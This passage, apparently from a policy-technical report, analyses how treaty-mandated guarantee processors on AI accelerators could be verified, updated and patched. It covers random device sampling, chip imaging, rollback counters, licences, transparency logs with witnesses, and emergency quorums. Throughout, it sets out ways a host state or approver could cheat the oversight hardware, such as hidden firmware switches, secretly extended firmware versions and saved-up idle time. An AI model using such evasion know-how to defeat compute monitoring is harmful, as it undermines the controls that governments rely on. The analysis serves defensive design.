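Testing the device's behaviour is a poor substitute. Tolk warns that tests will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly during testing but falsely in use. For example, altered firmware might certify any training run whose log contains one particular 12-byte number. Trying every possible number would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion per second.

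### Taking random devices apart

Because no test from outside is conclusive, inspectors take some devices to a laboratory they trust and dismantle them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 devices, or 5%, are altered, and the inspecting party picks 60 at random. The chance that it picks only unaltered ones is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 0.042

so it finds at least one altered device about 96% of the time. The shortcut 0.95⁶⁰, which ignores the shrinking batch, gives 4.6%, or a 95% chance of detection. The shortcut also shows that the size of the batch hardly matters. Sixty devices would do almost as well for a batch of 100,000, at a cost of 0.06% of the devices instead of 6%.

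| Altered devices among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 950 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 29 |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered device it opens. If it misses half of them, the 96% falls to about 78%.

Sampling works well only against cheating that needs many devices. In the earlier example, a host trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations under a limit of 10²⁶. If altered devices could hide only their own accelerators' work, the host would have to alter about a sixth of them, and a random sample of 17 would probably catch the cheating. But in Petrie and Aarne's counting scheme, a single device can add up the log and sign the certificate, so altering that one might be enough. The inspecting party should ask several devices, chosen at random after the run,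 to check the sum. Leaks are harder to prevent by sampling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one device.

The same study suggests dismantling or testing about one finished device in 1,000. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. (The study's footnote mistakenly gives this as the chance of including none.) Sampling three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. The study also proposes giving each buyer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to receive an altered batch.

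### Comparing a chip with its layout

After opening a device, a laboratory has to decide whether the chip inside is the right one. Tolk recommends using visual inspection, X-rays and microscopes to compare parts with a "golden copy" bought through a trusted channel. For standard parts, he also recommends buying anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. Anonymous buying doesn't give this protection for a guarantee processor made only for treaty devices. If the factory altered every chip, the golden copy would be altered too, so the published layout is a better reference.

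Technicians make the comparison by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and using software to match the images to the layout file. In 2023 researchers in Germany and Belgium tested this on four chips. One team altered the layouts and another looked for places where they differed from the chips. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. AI accelerators have much smaller features, which is another argument for making the guarantee processor with an older process.

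Imaging can also recover firmware from some kinds of read-only memory, because the factory writes the bits into the chip's physical structure. It is much less useful for flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge. Inspectors can therefore use a microscope to confirm the first program a chip runs, but they need to read updatable firmware out of the chip's memory.

An attacker might alter a chip without changing any visible wire. In 2013 researchers showed that changing only the impurities in a few transistors could weaken a chip's random number generator. Later work found that electron microscopes can reveal some such changes, but a laboratory has to look for them.

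### Choosing the device after the host's last look

Both sides want to be the last to inspect a device in private. The host wants to confirm that it leaks nothing, and the inspecting party that it is genuine. For warhead inspections, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way to satisfy both:

1. The parties design the equipment together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
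2. The host examines several finished copies privately and approves them.
3. The inspecting party picks one copy to use and one or more to take home. The parties put the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspecting party dismantles its copies at home.
5. Both parties test the chosen copy on site and then use it.

The host is the last to have private access to the copies, but cannot know which one will end up in the laboratory. This uncertainty gives the inspecting party little protection when there are few copies. If there are ten and the inspecting party takes one home, a host that alters five has a 28% chance that the copy in use is altered and the one in the laboratory is not. If the inspecting party takes four home, the host's best chance falls to 11%.

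MacArthur and colleagues had in mind an information barrier, which measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed answer, much as a guarantee processor would. The 1970s processor described earlier was a prototype of one. They acknowledged that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood its practicalities well. Joint development had been only partly demonstrated.

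### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tried some of these procedures between 2008 and 2010 in a mock dismantlement, using a cobalt-60 source in place of a nuclear bomb. According to Høibråten's *NWS and NNWS* (2011), they agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each country built a prototype that showed its result as a green or red light. The prototypes gave the expected result all four times inspectors used them in the 2009 exercise.

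The difficulties were mostly with custody. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, reports that some seals peeled off painted walls and that inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. To stop the host from swapping seals, the inspectors glued random patterns of glitter onto them and compared photographs later. This worked, but checking so many seals took a long time. Inspectors at times outnumbered the host's staff, so they could have taken measurements unsupervised.

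The 2010 exercise used a random selection like the one above for seals. The inspectors chose two sets, took one away for destructive analysis, and left the other with the host in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. Both sides lost sight of the bag before the host's staff applied the seals. A real host could have swapped the seals then, and the laboratory's results would not have applied to the ones on the container.

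In 2009 the host supplied all the equipment, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. Both teams still reported high confidence, even though NORSAR lists obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. Their confidence is poor evidence that the checks would have detected cheating, especially since relations between the teams grew friendlier during the week.

The two countries later tested the barrier on real plutonium. They also wrote its software in both Ada, a high-level language, and low-level assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Their paper for the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, still described authenticating equipment and then keeping custody of it as "elaborate and time-consuming".

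*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer Sandia concept in which the host would supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting party would supply its firmware. Each side would also bring its own hardware for communicating the result. The host could then be fairly sure that its secrets could not leak. The inspecting party would still need the readout and the random samples to check that the host's hardware really ran the supplied firmware.

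### Building in front of witnesses

The parties can avoid some of these problems by being present when the firmware is built and loaded. Federal certification of voting machines in the United States includes a similar step, in which a test laboratory makes a "trusted build". The staff start with a clean computer, check the hashes of the source code and tools, compile the software in front of witnesses, and record the hashes of the result. Election officials can later compare the hashes of an installed copy with the recorded ones.

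Witnesses can see that people followed the steps, but not what the compiler did. If the build is not reproducible, nobody can check it afterwards. People in the room can also break the rules. In May 2021 a county clerk in Colorado let an outsider attend the installation of a trusted build under another person's identity. Copies of the machines' hard drives later appeared online, and the state barred the county from using the equipment. A jury convicted the clerk in 2024. Rival states would watch each other more closely than colleagues do, but they would need to agree beforehand on who could enter and what each person could bring.

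Each party could read a guarantee processor's memory chip with its own equipment before a technician soldered it in, then watch the board go into its enclosure and put its own seal on the enclosure. *International Security Applications* proposes a permanent version of this for factories, with cameras, a representative of each bloc on site, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer.

### After installation

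Seals and cameras then have to protect the devices for years. The same study suggests random visits to check for tampering. It also suggests that the devices log every period without power, which the host would have to explain. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that merely shows evidence of tampering is enough for verification.

A firmware update does not break a seal, so the inspecting party has to establish again what the devices contain after each update. By then the host has a good reason to keep them, because a guarantee processor may have handled the weights of a valuable model. Tolk states that random selection is impossible once equipment has measured a sensitive item.

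As a partial answer, MacArthur and colleagues' design rules suggest that equipment should store nothing secret when it is switched off. A guarantee processor that followed this rule could safely leave the site, but the host would have to trust that the particular device had followed it. The parties could instead dismantle sample devices in a jointly guarded room at the data centre, destroy the remains there and let the inspectors leave with only their findings. Opening a device's enclosure should then erase its keys but leave its firmware intact, because the firmware is the evidence the inspectors need.

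## Keeping every device on one public version

Valid signatures on a device's firmware show that the approvers authorised it at some point, but the device may still be running a different version from other devices. After a few years of updates, there will be many properly signed versions of a guarantee processor's firmware. Some will have known bugs or outdated limits, and a host can gain by keeping one of these on some of its devices. It can gain more from a version that enough approvers signed in secret, because nobody else would know to look for it.

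Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are good enough for devices that only report, since each report shows which rules the device was applying. Devices that enforce rules need more than voluntary updates, because an owner who disliked a stricter version could choose not to install it.

### Counters that only go up

A device with rollback protection keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower one. If the number were in an ordinary memory chip, the host could copy the chip's contents before an update and restore them afterwards. Many chips therefore keep the number in fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can reset. A row of 64 fuses can record 64 increases. If the number rose every month, the device would run out of fuses in a little over five years, so the approvers should raise it only for releases that fix a security flaw or change a rule.

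The drawback is that nobody can undo a faulty release by reinstalling the previous one. Suppose version 8 makes guarantee processors freeze whenever a training run uses more than 4,000 accelerators. The counter prevents an engineer from reinstalling version 7, as they would on ordinary equipment, so the approvers have to sign a version 9. If that is version 7's code with a higher number, a reproducible build lets them quickly check that only the number has changed, but the data centre still stands idle while they collect the signatures.

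Engineers can reduce this risk by having the device raise its counter only after the new version has run properly for a trial period. OpenTitan's chip has room for two firmware images, so the old one could stay in place during the trial. The trial needs a short deadline, or a host could keep interrupting it to preserve the old version.

### Forcing the update

Rollback protection has no effect on a device that never installs the new version. FlexHEG's designers describe two ways to force the host to update. One is the expiry date mentioned earlier, which the device checks against an onboard clock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the very first versions expire after about one month, and that versions last longer as the firmware becomes more stable.

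In Petrie and Aarne's study, the alternative is a periodic licence that names a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the accelerator has run too long without a new licence, or if the processor's own firmware is older than that minimum.

The approvers cannot shorten an expiry date after signing it. If they discover on day 10 that version 7 has a serious flaw, a device that does not install the fix can keep running version 7 until day 90. With weekly licences, they could name version 8 as the new minimum and no device would run version 7 after day 17. But whoever signs the licences could then stop the chips by withholding renewals for a week instead of three months. Petrie and Aarne also note that frequent renewals burden operators.

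### Clocks and saved-up time

Either method fails if the host can make the device mismeasure how much time has passed. Small errors hardly matter, since a clock running 1% slow would be less than a day behind after 90 days. The greater danger is that the host could stop the clock. An onboard clock needs its own battery inside the enclosure, or it will stop whenever the host cuts the power.

Petrie and Aarne's other option is to count the processor's cycles and lock the device down at a set number, which would be about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ for a 1 GHz processor running for 90 days. But the count stops when the processor is off, so an operator could secretly leave chips unused and save their 90 days for later. A state that expected stricter rules in a year could store a few thousand new devices, then run them under the old rules for a full 90 days after everyone else had lost that option. Petrie and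 Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk. The reports would show which chips had been idle, but the inspecting party would then have to decide whether an idle chip was broken, waiting for installation or being saved for later.

A similar problem would arise if the host could slow the guarantee processor's clock without slowing the accelerator, because each counted cycle would then cover more of the accelerator's work. A battery-powered clock avoids both problems, so it seems the better choice wherever the battery will last as long as the device.

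### Isolated sites

Some data centres will have no internet connection, especially those that hold valuable models. Licences and updates can reach them by any channel, including a hand-carried memory stick. Dalrymple wants flexHEG to work behind a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in but not out. He proposes that the devices receive authenticated rules about every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

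If each message carried three ML-DSA-44 signatures, the signatures would add only about 1 MB of data a day. Signing 144 messages a day is harder, because people cannot hold a key ceremony every 10 minutes. Computers would have to sign automatically, with keys that are easier to steal than keys in a safe. Those keys should therefore be able to renew licences but not approve firmware. The device should also accept a higher minimum version only with proof that the approvers have signed that version. Otherwise, a thief could stop every chip by sending licences that require a version that does not exist.

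A host could also record the incoming stream and play it to its devices a month late. A device with its own clock would detect the delay, but one that got the date only from the stream would not. Because nothing can leave through a data diode, inspectors would have to collect attestation reports from the site in person.

A device that has been isolated for a long time may also have missed changes in the list of approvers. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) describes networked meters whose updates need a group's approval. Each update comes with a chain of public keys, in which the group's old key signs the next key, which signs the one after it, and the meter follows the chain to the current key. A treaty device could catch up in the same way. But until it did, it would still trust the old key it had stored, so the former approvers would have to destroy their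 old private keys.

### Waiting for the others to update first

Until an old version expires, both it and the new version work. *International Security Applications* points out that a state could exploit this by delaying an update until other states have installed it. Rollback protection then stops the others from going back, so only the state that waited can break the new rules.

Suppose version 8 lowers the limit on a training run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, and version 7 remains valid for another 90 days. In that time, a site with 10,000 accelerators, each averaging 10¹⁵ operations per second, can do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for three runs at two and a half times the new limit. Every state that suspects the others of planning this has a reason to wait until they have installed version 8 before installing it itself.

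The approvers could remove a state's reason to delay installing an update by releasing the update before the rule changes. They would release version 8 several weeks before version 7 expires, and version 8 would apply the old limit until that expiry. A state would then gain nothing by waiting to install it. This works only for changes that the parties can plan. If a new limit has to apply immediately, some devices will still be on the old version, and the best the parties can do is keep licence periods short.

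### Secretly extending the old version

As mentioned earlier, letting approvers extend a version's lifetime is a remedy when one of them refuses to sign. But it also allows a different kind of cheating, which *International Security Applications* describes.

Suppose any one of five approvers may extend version 7. All five sign version 8, which has a lower limit. One of them then secretly signs a six-month extension of version 7 and gives it only to devices in its own data centres. The extension passes the devices' signature check, and they cannot detect that version 8 exists.

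Requiring more signatures for an extension would help, but it would make it easier for a few approvers to block one. The study also offers attestation as a remedy, but acknowledges that a state could get around it by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and running them in a secret data centre.

The study also suggests preventing the conflicting signatures. Each approver would keep its private key inside its own guarantee processor. That device would put a serial number or a date into everything it signed, keep a record of what it had signed, and refuse to sign two updates or extensions that conflicted. The study leaves the details to further research.

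The refusal would be more useful than the numbers. If the device only numbered its signatures, the secret extension might be number 42, and the other approvers would notice the gap only when number 43 arrived with the next update, perhaps months later. The refusal also has to work in the opposite order. If an approver signed the extension before version 8, its signing device would have to reject version 8 until the extension expired, and the other approvers would at least see that something was blocking it.

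This would still be weak protection against a determined state. The approver has the signing device in its own building, with no inspector present, and would need to extract only one key, whereas cheating with altered guarantee processors usually means opening many of them. A backup device with the same key would also have its own counter and could sign a second number 42. The parties could reduce both risks by keeping all the signing devices at a jointly guarded site, with procedures like ICANN's for the internet's root key.

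The signing device would not catch approvers who never contradict themselves. If an update needs three of five signatures and an extension needs two, three approvers could sign version 8 while the other two extend version 7, and nobody would have signed both. The two thresholds must add up to more than the number of approvers to guarantee that somebody has signed both.

### Transparency logs

A more reliable defence is to have the devices reject anything that the approvers have not published. A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove any without being detected. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes the best-known use, in which web browsers accept a website's certificate only with proof that it appears in a suitable log. A treaty device could apply the same rule to firmware, extensions and licences.

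The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four entries, for versions 5 to 8, and h₅ to h₈ as their hashes, the operator calculates:

a = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)

b = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)

root = H(a ‖ b)

Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that version 7 is in the log, the operator supplies h₈ and a, which form an inclusion proof. The device hashes its own copy of version 7 to get h₇, combines it with h₈ to get b, combines a with b, and checks that the result equals the published root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If a treaty's log gained one version a month for 20 years, a proof would need eight. A similar proof shows that a newer root still covers all the entries under an older one, which exposes an operator that deletes an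 entry.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols* concludes that nobody has to trust the log's operator, because anyone can check the data the log produces. Other designs do rely on the operator. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for processing data from many users' devices, the inclusion proof is the operator's signature on a statement that the entry is in the log. A device can check the signature without contacting the log, but it has to trust the operator to handle the signing key properly. Rival states should instead require the hashes that prove an entry is in the log.

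Even then, a dishonest operator could show devices in one data centre a tree that contains the secret extension and show everyone else a tree without it. The proofs would be valid in both trees. Apple forbids operators from doing this in its rules for logs of website certificates, but a device also needs a way to detect it.

The usual way to keep every device on one public version is to have witnesses, which are independently run computers that follow the log. According to Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, witnesses check that a log has only added entries and then countersign its latest root. A witness that has already signed one version of the tree will refuse to sign a root that contradicts it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) recommends that witnesses also check that the date is plausible, that the sequence numbers rise,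 and that each record contains the correct hash of the one before it. These checks are fast and automatic, but they do not assess the quality of the firmware.

Each approver could run one witness. If devices required countersignatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots could both be valid only if at least three witnesses signed both. If devices required three, a single dishonest witness would be enough. Requiring more countersignatures makes it easier for a few approvers to hold up an update by switching off their witnesses, but they could hardly claim to need more time to review it, since witnesses don't review updates.

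### Checking a proof offline

A device can check all of this offline. *Contour* (2017), a design that publishes software hashes through a blockchain, sends the proof of inclusion with the software. A package for a treaty device would contain the firmware, the approvers' signatures, the hashes for the inclusion proof, the root and the witnesses' countersignatures. With 20 hashes and four Ed25519 countersignatures, the log would add less than 1 kB. The device would need to store only the witnesses' public keys.

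An inclusion proof shows that a version is public, but not that it is the newest. In *Papaya* (2021), a system for training AI models on data from many users' devices, each device fetches the log's latest root from the server through the same interface the auditors use. An isolated device cannot do this and has to rely on the minimum version named in its licences. The approvers should therefore log the licences too, because otherwise they could send a lower minimum to a favoured site.

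With such a log, an approver that wanted to extend version 7 would have to publish the extension before any device accepted it. This rule would also cover chips that a state claims to have lost, which attestation would never reach. The log would also reveal firmware signed for a single site, because that version would need its own entry.

Logging also helps an approver discover that somebody has stolen its key. Notes on the Debian Wiki from a meeting in October 2025 propose logging each use of the key that signs Debian's releases, so that any use can be detected. The notes suggest several witnesses and more than one log, in case one is unavailable, but this is still a plan. For a treaty, the log would also help an approver prove its innocence, because the approver could point out that no device would have accepted an unlogged signature.

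Finally, the log would protect the host. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that a flexHEG device will stop their chips only under openly disclosed rules. He accepts that some rules may include confidential data, such as data for security tests. The log could contain only a hash of that data, which would reveal when the data changed but not its contents.

### Logs in use in 2026

The closest deployed example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on servers for requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurement of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log can read it. Apple publishes the software, including the servers' boot firmware, within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the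 relevant updates become available first. Apple has also released tools and documentation to help outsiders check its claims.

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and Nvidia's GPUs. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware used for the service. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. Apple says its transparency commitments cover every component, from firmware to applications, and that it will publish all the binaries. If that includes Nvidia's GPU firmware, outsiders will be able to examine its binaries, though not necessarily its source code. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

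A treaty could use the same basic design, but it would need different rules. Apple alone approves the software, and the 90-day limit means a malicious version could handle users' requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple had seen more than its hash. A treaty log should contain the complete firmware and its source before any device accepts the version.

Rekor, run by the Sigstore project, is a general-purpose public log of software signatures. The system described in *Confidential Federated Computations* uses it to publish binaries and data access rules. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists one log valid since January 2021 and a new one valid since October 2025. Sigstore expects to shut down the new log once its 2026 replacement is ready, and it warns users not to hard-code the log's address into systems that are difficult to update. Treaty devices might last a decade, so they should depend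 on the witnesses' keys rather than on any particular log.

Witnesses are less mature. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, the ArmoredWitness network is the first lasting one that can support many logs, whatever they contain. But a single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, and Transparency.dev says that more independent operators would strengthen it. Google also runs newer test witnesses, though its production witness was still in preparation. IPng, an independent network operator, reports in *Certificate Transparency* that it too runs test witnesses and is building a production one. States could reuse the software and the common specification for requesting countersignatures, but they would have to operate their own witnesses.

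### Stopping a bad release

A transparency log reveals a bad release but does not stop it. If enough approvers sign malicious firmware, the operator will add it to the log, the witnesses will countersign the new root and the devices will install it.

To stop a release, the parties need time to examine it before it can run. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* describes a system in which the manufacturer first publishes the hash of the new firmware, and a cooling-off period follows. The system also includes a function for vetoing firmware. After the cooling-off period, the manufacturer asks at least 2f + 1 other members of the group to produce a threshold signature, where f is the number of dishonest members the group can tolerate. The meter starts the new firmware only if that signature is valid.

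A treaty device that requires a second round of signatures after the two-week waiting period is safe from a host that blocks its messages, because it installs nothing until the signatures arrive. If the device instead installed anything that nobody had vetoed after two weeks, a host that wanted a malicious version installed could keep the veto from reaching it. But the waiting period would also delay the repair of a flaw that attackers were already using.

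## Emergency patches under multi-party approval

Guarantee processors of the same design share the same flaws, so a delayed patch can leave every data centre under the agreement exposed. But if the approvers drop the waiting period for urgent patches, a state can rush through a harmful change by calling it urgent.

The state that finds a flaw first may also prefer not to report it. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the patch. Under a treaty, a flaw that hid training runs could be worth even more to the state that found it, and that state would lose the advantage by reporting it.

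### How long a flaw stays open

In an illustrative case, engineers take 3 days to write a patch, and the approvers, working in parallel, take 10 days to review it. The host then keeps the old firmware until it expires, up to 90 days later, so the flaw stays open for up to 3 + 10 + 90 = 103 days. If the device instead needs a new licence every week, and each licence names a minimum firmware version, the flaw stays open for up to 3 + 10 + 7 = 20 days.

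| Arrangement | Writing the patch | Review | Old firmware still runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, 90-day expiry | 3 days | 10 days | Up to 90 days | 103 days |
| Two-day review, 90-day expiry | 3 days | 2 days | Up to 90 days | 95 days |
| Full review, weekly licences | 3 days | 10 days | Up to 7 days | 20 days |
| Two-day review, weekly licences | 3 days | 2 days | Up to 7 days | 12 days |

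Weekly licences save 83 days without weakening the review, whereas rushing the review saves only eight. The parties should therefore shorten the licences before considering an emergency procedure. They should also have the approvers work in parallel, because five consecutive 10-day reviews would take 40 days longer.

These totals assume the host delays installing the patch as long as it can, as it might if the flaw helped it cheat. If the flaw instead let outsiders steal the host's model weights, the host would want the patch as soon as the approvers signed it, and the review would account for most of the exposure. Short licences therefore mainly protect the inspecting party from the host, while the main benefit of a quick review is to protect the host from outsiders.

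### How quickly attackers and operators act

Most of the evidence on real delays comes from ordinary software. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports averages of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can greatly lower such an average.

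*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation, which extreme cases affect less than the mean, was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.93% in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the share for 2024 at 23.6%, so the share shows no clear trend. For roughly a quarter of exploited flaws, even an instant patch after publication would have come too late, while for half of them a 20-day response would have come at least 60 days before known exploitation.

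AI tools could shorten the delay for the rest. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, its model Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. SecurityWeek adds that the model produced attacks giving an intruder higher privileges for eight of the flaws, all within 18 hours. Anthropic says turning these into a real campaign would take further work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also found that its publicly available models could do the same with their safety filters off, though less successfully.

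Evidence of such attacks in the field is weaker. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) claims that AI has cut attackers' time from months to hours, but Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help, about the same rate as for other flaws. That figure concerns the discovery of flaws, but approvers should worry more about what attackers do after a patch is published. With open-source firmware, an attacker can compare two versions line by line and see what the engineers fixed. Approvers should assume that a capable attacker will have a working exploit within a day.

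Operators took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon data reported by IT Brew. CPO Magazine reports that organisations had patched only 26% of those flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to get Windows patches to 90% of enrolled devices.

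Firmware is probably slower still to patch, because installing it usually means restarting the machine, and suppliers may have to pass the patch along. In March 2025 AMI, which writes firmware for the management controllers in many companies' servers, fixed a flaw that let attackers take over a controller without a password. Server makers then had to build the fix into their own firmware before their customers could install it. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in late June, more than three months after AMI's fix. A treaty device with one shared design would avoid the server makers' extra step, but an operator in the middle of a long training run would still have a reason to put off the restart. At the 43-day median, even a well-meaning host would leave the flaw open for 56 days in the example above, unless a licence forced it to act sooner.

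### Emergency quorums

Suppose four of five approvers must sign ordinary firmware but only three must sign an emergency patch. Three dishonest approvers could then install malicious firmware through the emergency route. The lower threshold would in effect apply to everything an emergency patch could change.

The parties could limit what an emergency patch can change, but the limit would bind dishonest approvers only if the device itself enforced it. If emergency patches could replace the large checking program but not the small core that holds the keys, three approvers could still make the checker certify an oversized training run. A safer rule would let emergency approvers turn features off but never add code. For example, if somebody found a flaw in the code that reads compressed logs, three approvers could sign a message turning off that feature, and hosts would send uncompressed logs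 until a full patch arrived. The rule would have to exclude any feature that performs a check, since turning it off would help a party cheat. A flaw in essential code would still require a patch.

Blockchain projects have used emergency signing in public. Some let a small council quickly change programs that hold large sums of money. One example is Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a software change normally needs a vote by holders of the network's token and takes at least 42 days. Nine of the 12 members of its Security Council, acting together, can skip the vote. In a security emergency, their change takes effect immediately, but they must later publish a report justifying it. Their routine changes must wait at least 11 days. Token holders can vote to take these powers away.

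Arbitrum's emergency route skips the wait but needs as many signatures as the council's routine route. Routine changes needed only seven signatures until the project raised the number to nine, according to ChainSecurity, which audited the change. Treaty parties could likewise keep the 4-of-5 rule in an emergency and save time by having reviewers on call. Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* says members should be reachable in an emergency, take part in drills and live in different time zones. Reviewers would still need to rebuild and read the patch, which is easier if it changes only a few lines.

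Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency power in April 2026 to freeze 30,766 ether after somebody stole $292 million from KelpDAO. The frozen ether was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced a core program with a version that could act in the name of any account, moved the money, and restored the original program in the same operation. Releasing the money requires a separate decision by Arbitrum's governance. Several people who replied to the announcement approved of the result but objected that the council had published no criteria for using this power and that nothing confined the technique to stolen money.

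On a guarantee processor, such a brief swap could go unnoticed between checks, as it could between Nvidia's daily checks. The device would therefore need to record every version it had run since its last report and sign that list too. The approvers should also log the time of each emergency release. Arbitrum's announcement dates the freeze to the evening of 21 April, Eastern time, but The Block had reported it almost a day earlier.

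Lit Protocol, a company that runs a key-management service inside protected processors, has a much lower barrier to approving new code. Its key server releases secrets only to code whose hash the signers have approved. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* says that two of four signers can approve a hash, that the company controls all four keys, and that there is no waiting period, so outsiders have no time to object. The signers are supposed to recompute the hash and review the changes before they approve it. The company suggests that customers who want a review period run their own copy with their own signers.

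Older versions remain approved until two signers remove them, so Lit's engineers can return to a working version immediately if a new one fails. But a version with a known flaw can keep receiving secrets until it is removed. A treaty device with rollback protection would be unable to return to its earlier version after a bad patch.

### Patches that lapse unless ratified

The approvers could also allow provisional patches, which would need three of five signatures and lapse after 14 days unless a fourth approver ratified them. The deadline limits the damage from false reports. In 14 days, the site with 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of a 10²⁶ limit. But the deadline does almost nothing to stop a leak, because a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send out one terabyte of model weights in 80 seconds. Provisional patches should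 therefore never be able to change the code that controls what leaves the device.

The device should also accept only one provisional patch between fully approved releases. Otherwise three approvers could sign a new one every two weeks and never need a fourth approver. The drawback is that correcting a mistake in a provisional patch would have to wait for full approval.

The parties also have to decide what the device does when the patch lapses. If it returns to the old version, it restores a flaw that attackers have had two weeks to study. If it shuts down, two approvers can stop every chip by refusing to ratify. It could also switch to simpler firmware that everyone approved beforehand.

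### Keys that can only halt devices

A small group can more safely hold a key that can only stop a device than one that can also change its code. ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain accounts, has an eight-member Security Council. Any four members can cancel a malicious proposal, but they cannot use this power to pass a proposal of their own.

Stopping AI chips does more harm than cancelling a proposal. If one approver could halt every device, it could do so during a crisis or just before a rival launched a product. The parties could require two signatures, end each halt after 72 hours, limit how many halts each approver may sign per year, and apply each halt to all sites, including the signers' own. The last rule would not deter a state that had secretly exempted its own chips from halts.

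A dishonest host could also keep the halt message from reaching its devices. An honest host that feared for its model weights could switch off its machines without needing anybody's key. Withholding licences is a more reliable way to stop devices, though it can take up to seven days if licences are weekly. With the 10-minute messages that Dalrymple proposes, it could take minutes if devices stopped whenever the messages did.

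Devices that only report do not need a halt key. The inspecting party can reject reports from the flawed version until the host installs the patch. But a state could raise a false alarm about the firmware to gain two weeks without monitoring, so the parties would need a substitute ready, such as on-site inspectors and independent records of power use.

### Reviewing a patch in secret

If a published patch can give attackers an exploit within a day, the approvers have a reason to withhold it until devices can install it. They could put a hash of the source code in the transparency log, review the code in private, and publish it after the flawed version has expired. This is an exception to the principle that nobody should run unpublished firmware, so the device should enforce the later publication. It could reject the next ordinary release unless it comes with proof that the log contains the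 missing source.

Secrecy of this kind protects the devices from the public but not from the approvers, who are among the most worrying potential attackers. During a 10-day review, five governments would know about a flaw in one another's devices, and any of them could build an exploit on the first day. Where possible, the approvers could first turn off the affected feature on every device. Reviewers could also work in a jointly guarded building without phones until they finished, which might be practical for a one-day review but hardly for a 10-day one.

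The party that reported the flaw would have known about it for even longer. The parties could require it to tell all the approvers at the same moment, but they could not prove when it had found the flaw.

### Separate keys and pre-approved firmware

Software distributors reduce the need for emergency signatures by giving different keys different jobs. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design that grew out of research by Justin Cappos and colleagues, has four main signing roles:

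- Root keys, which their holders normally keep offline, name the keys for the other roles and set the number of signatures each role needs.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the files that devices may install.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of the current versions of those records, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones.
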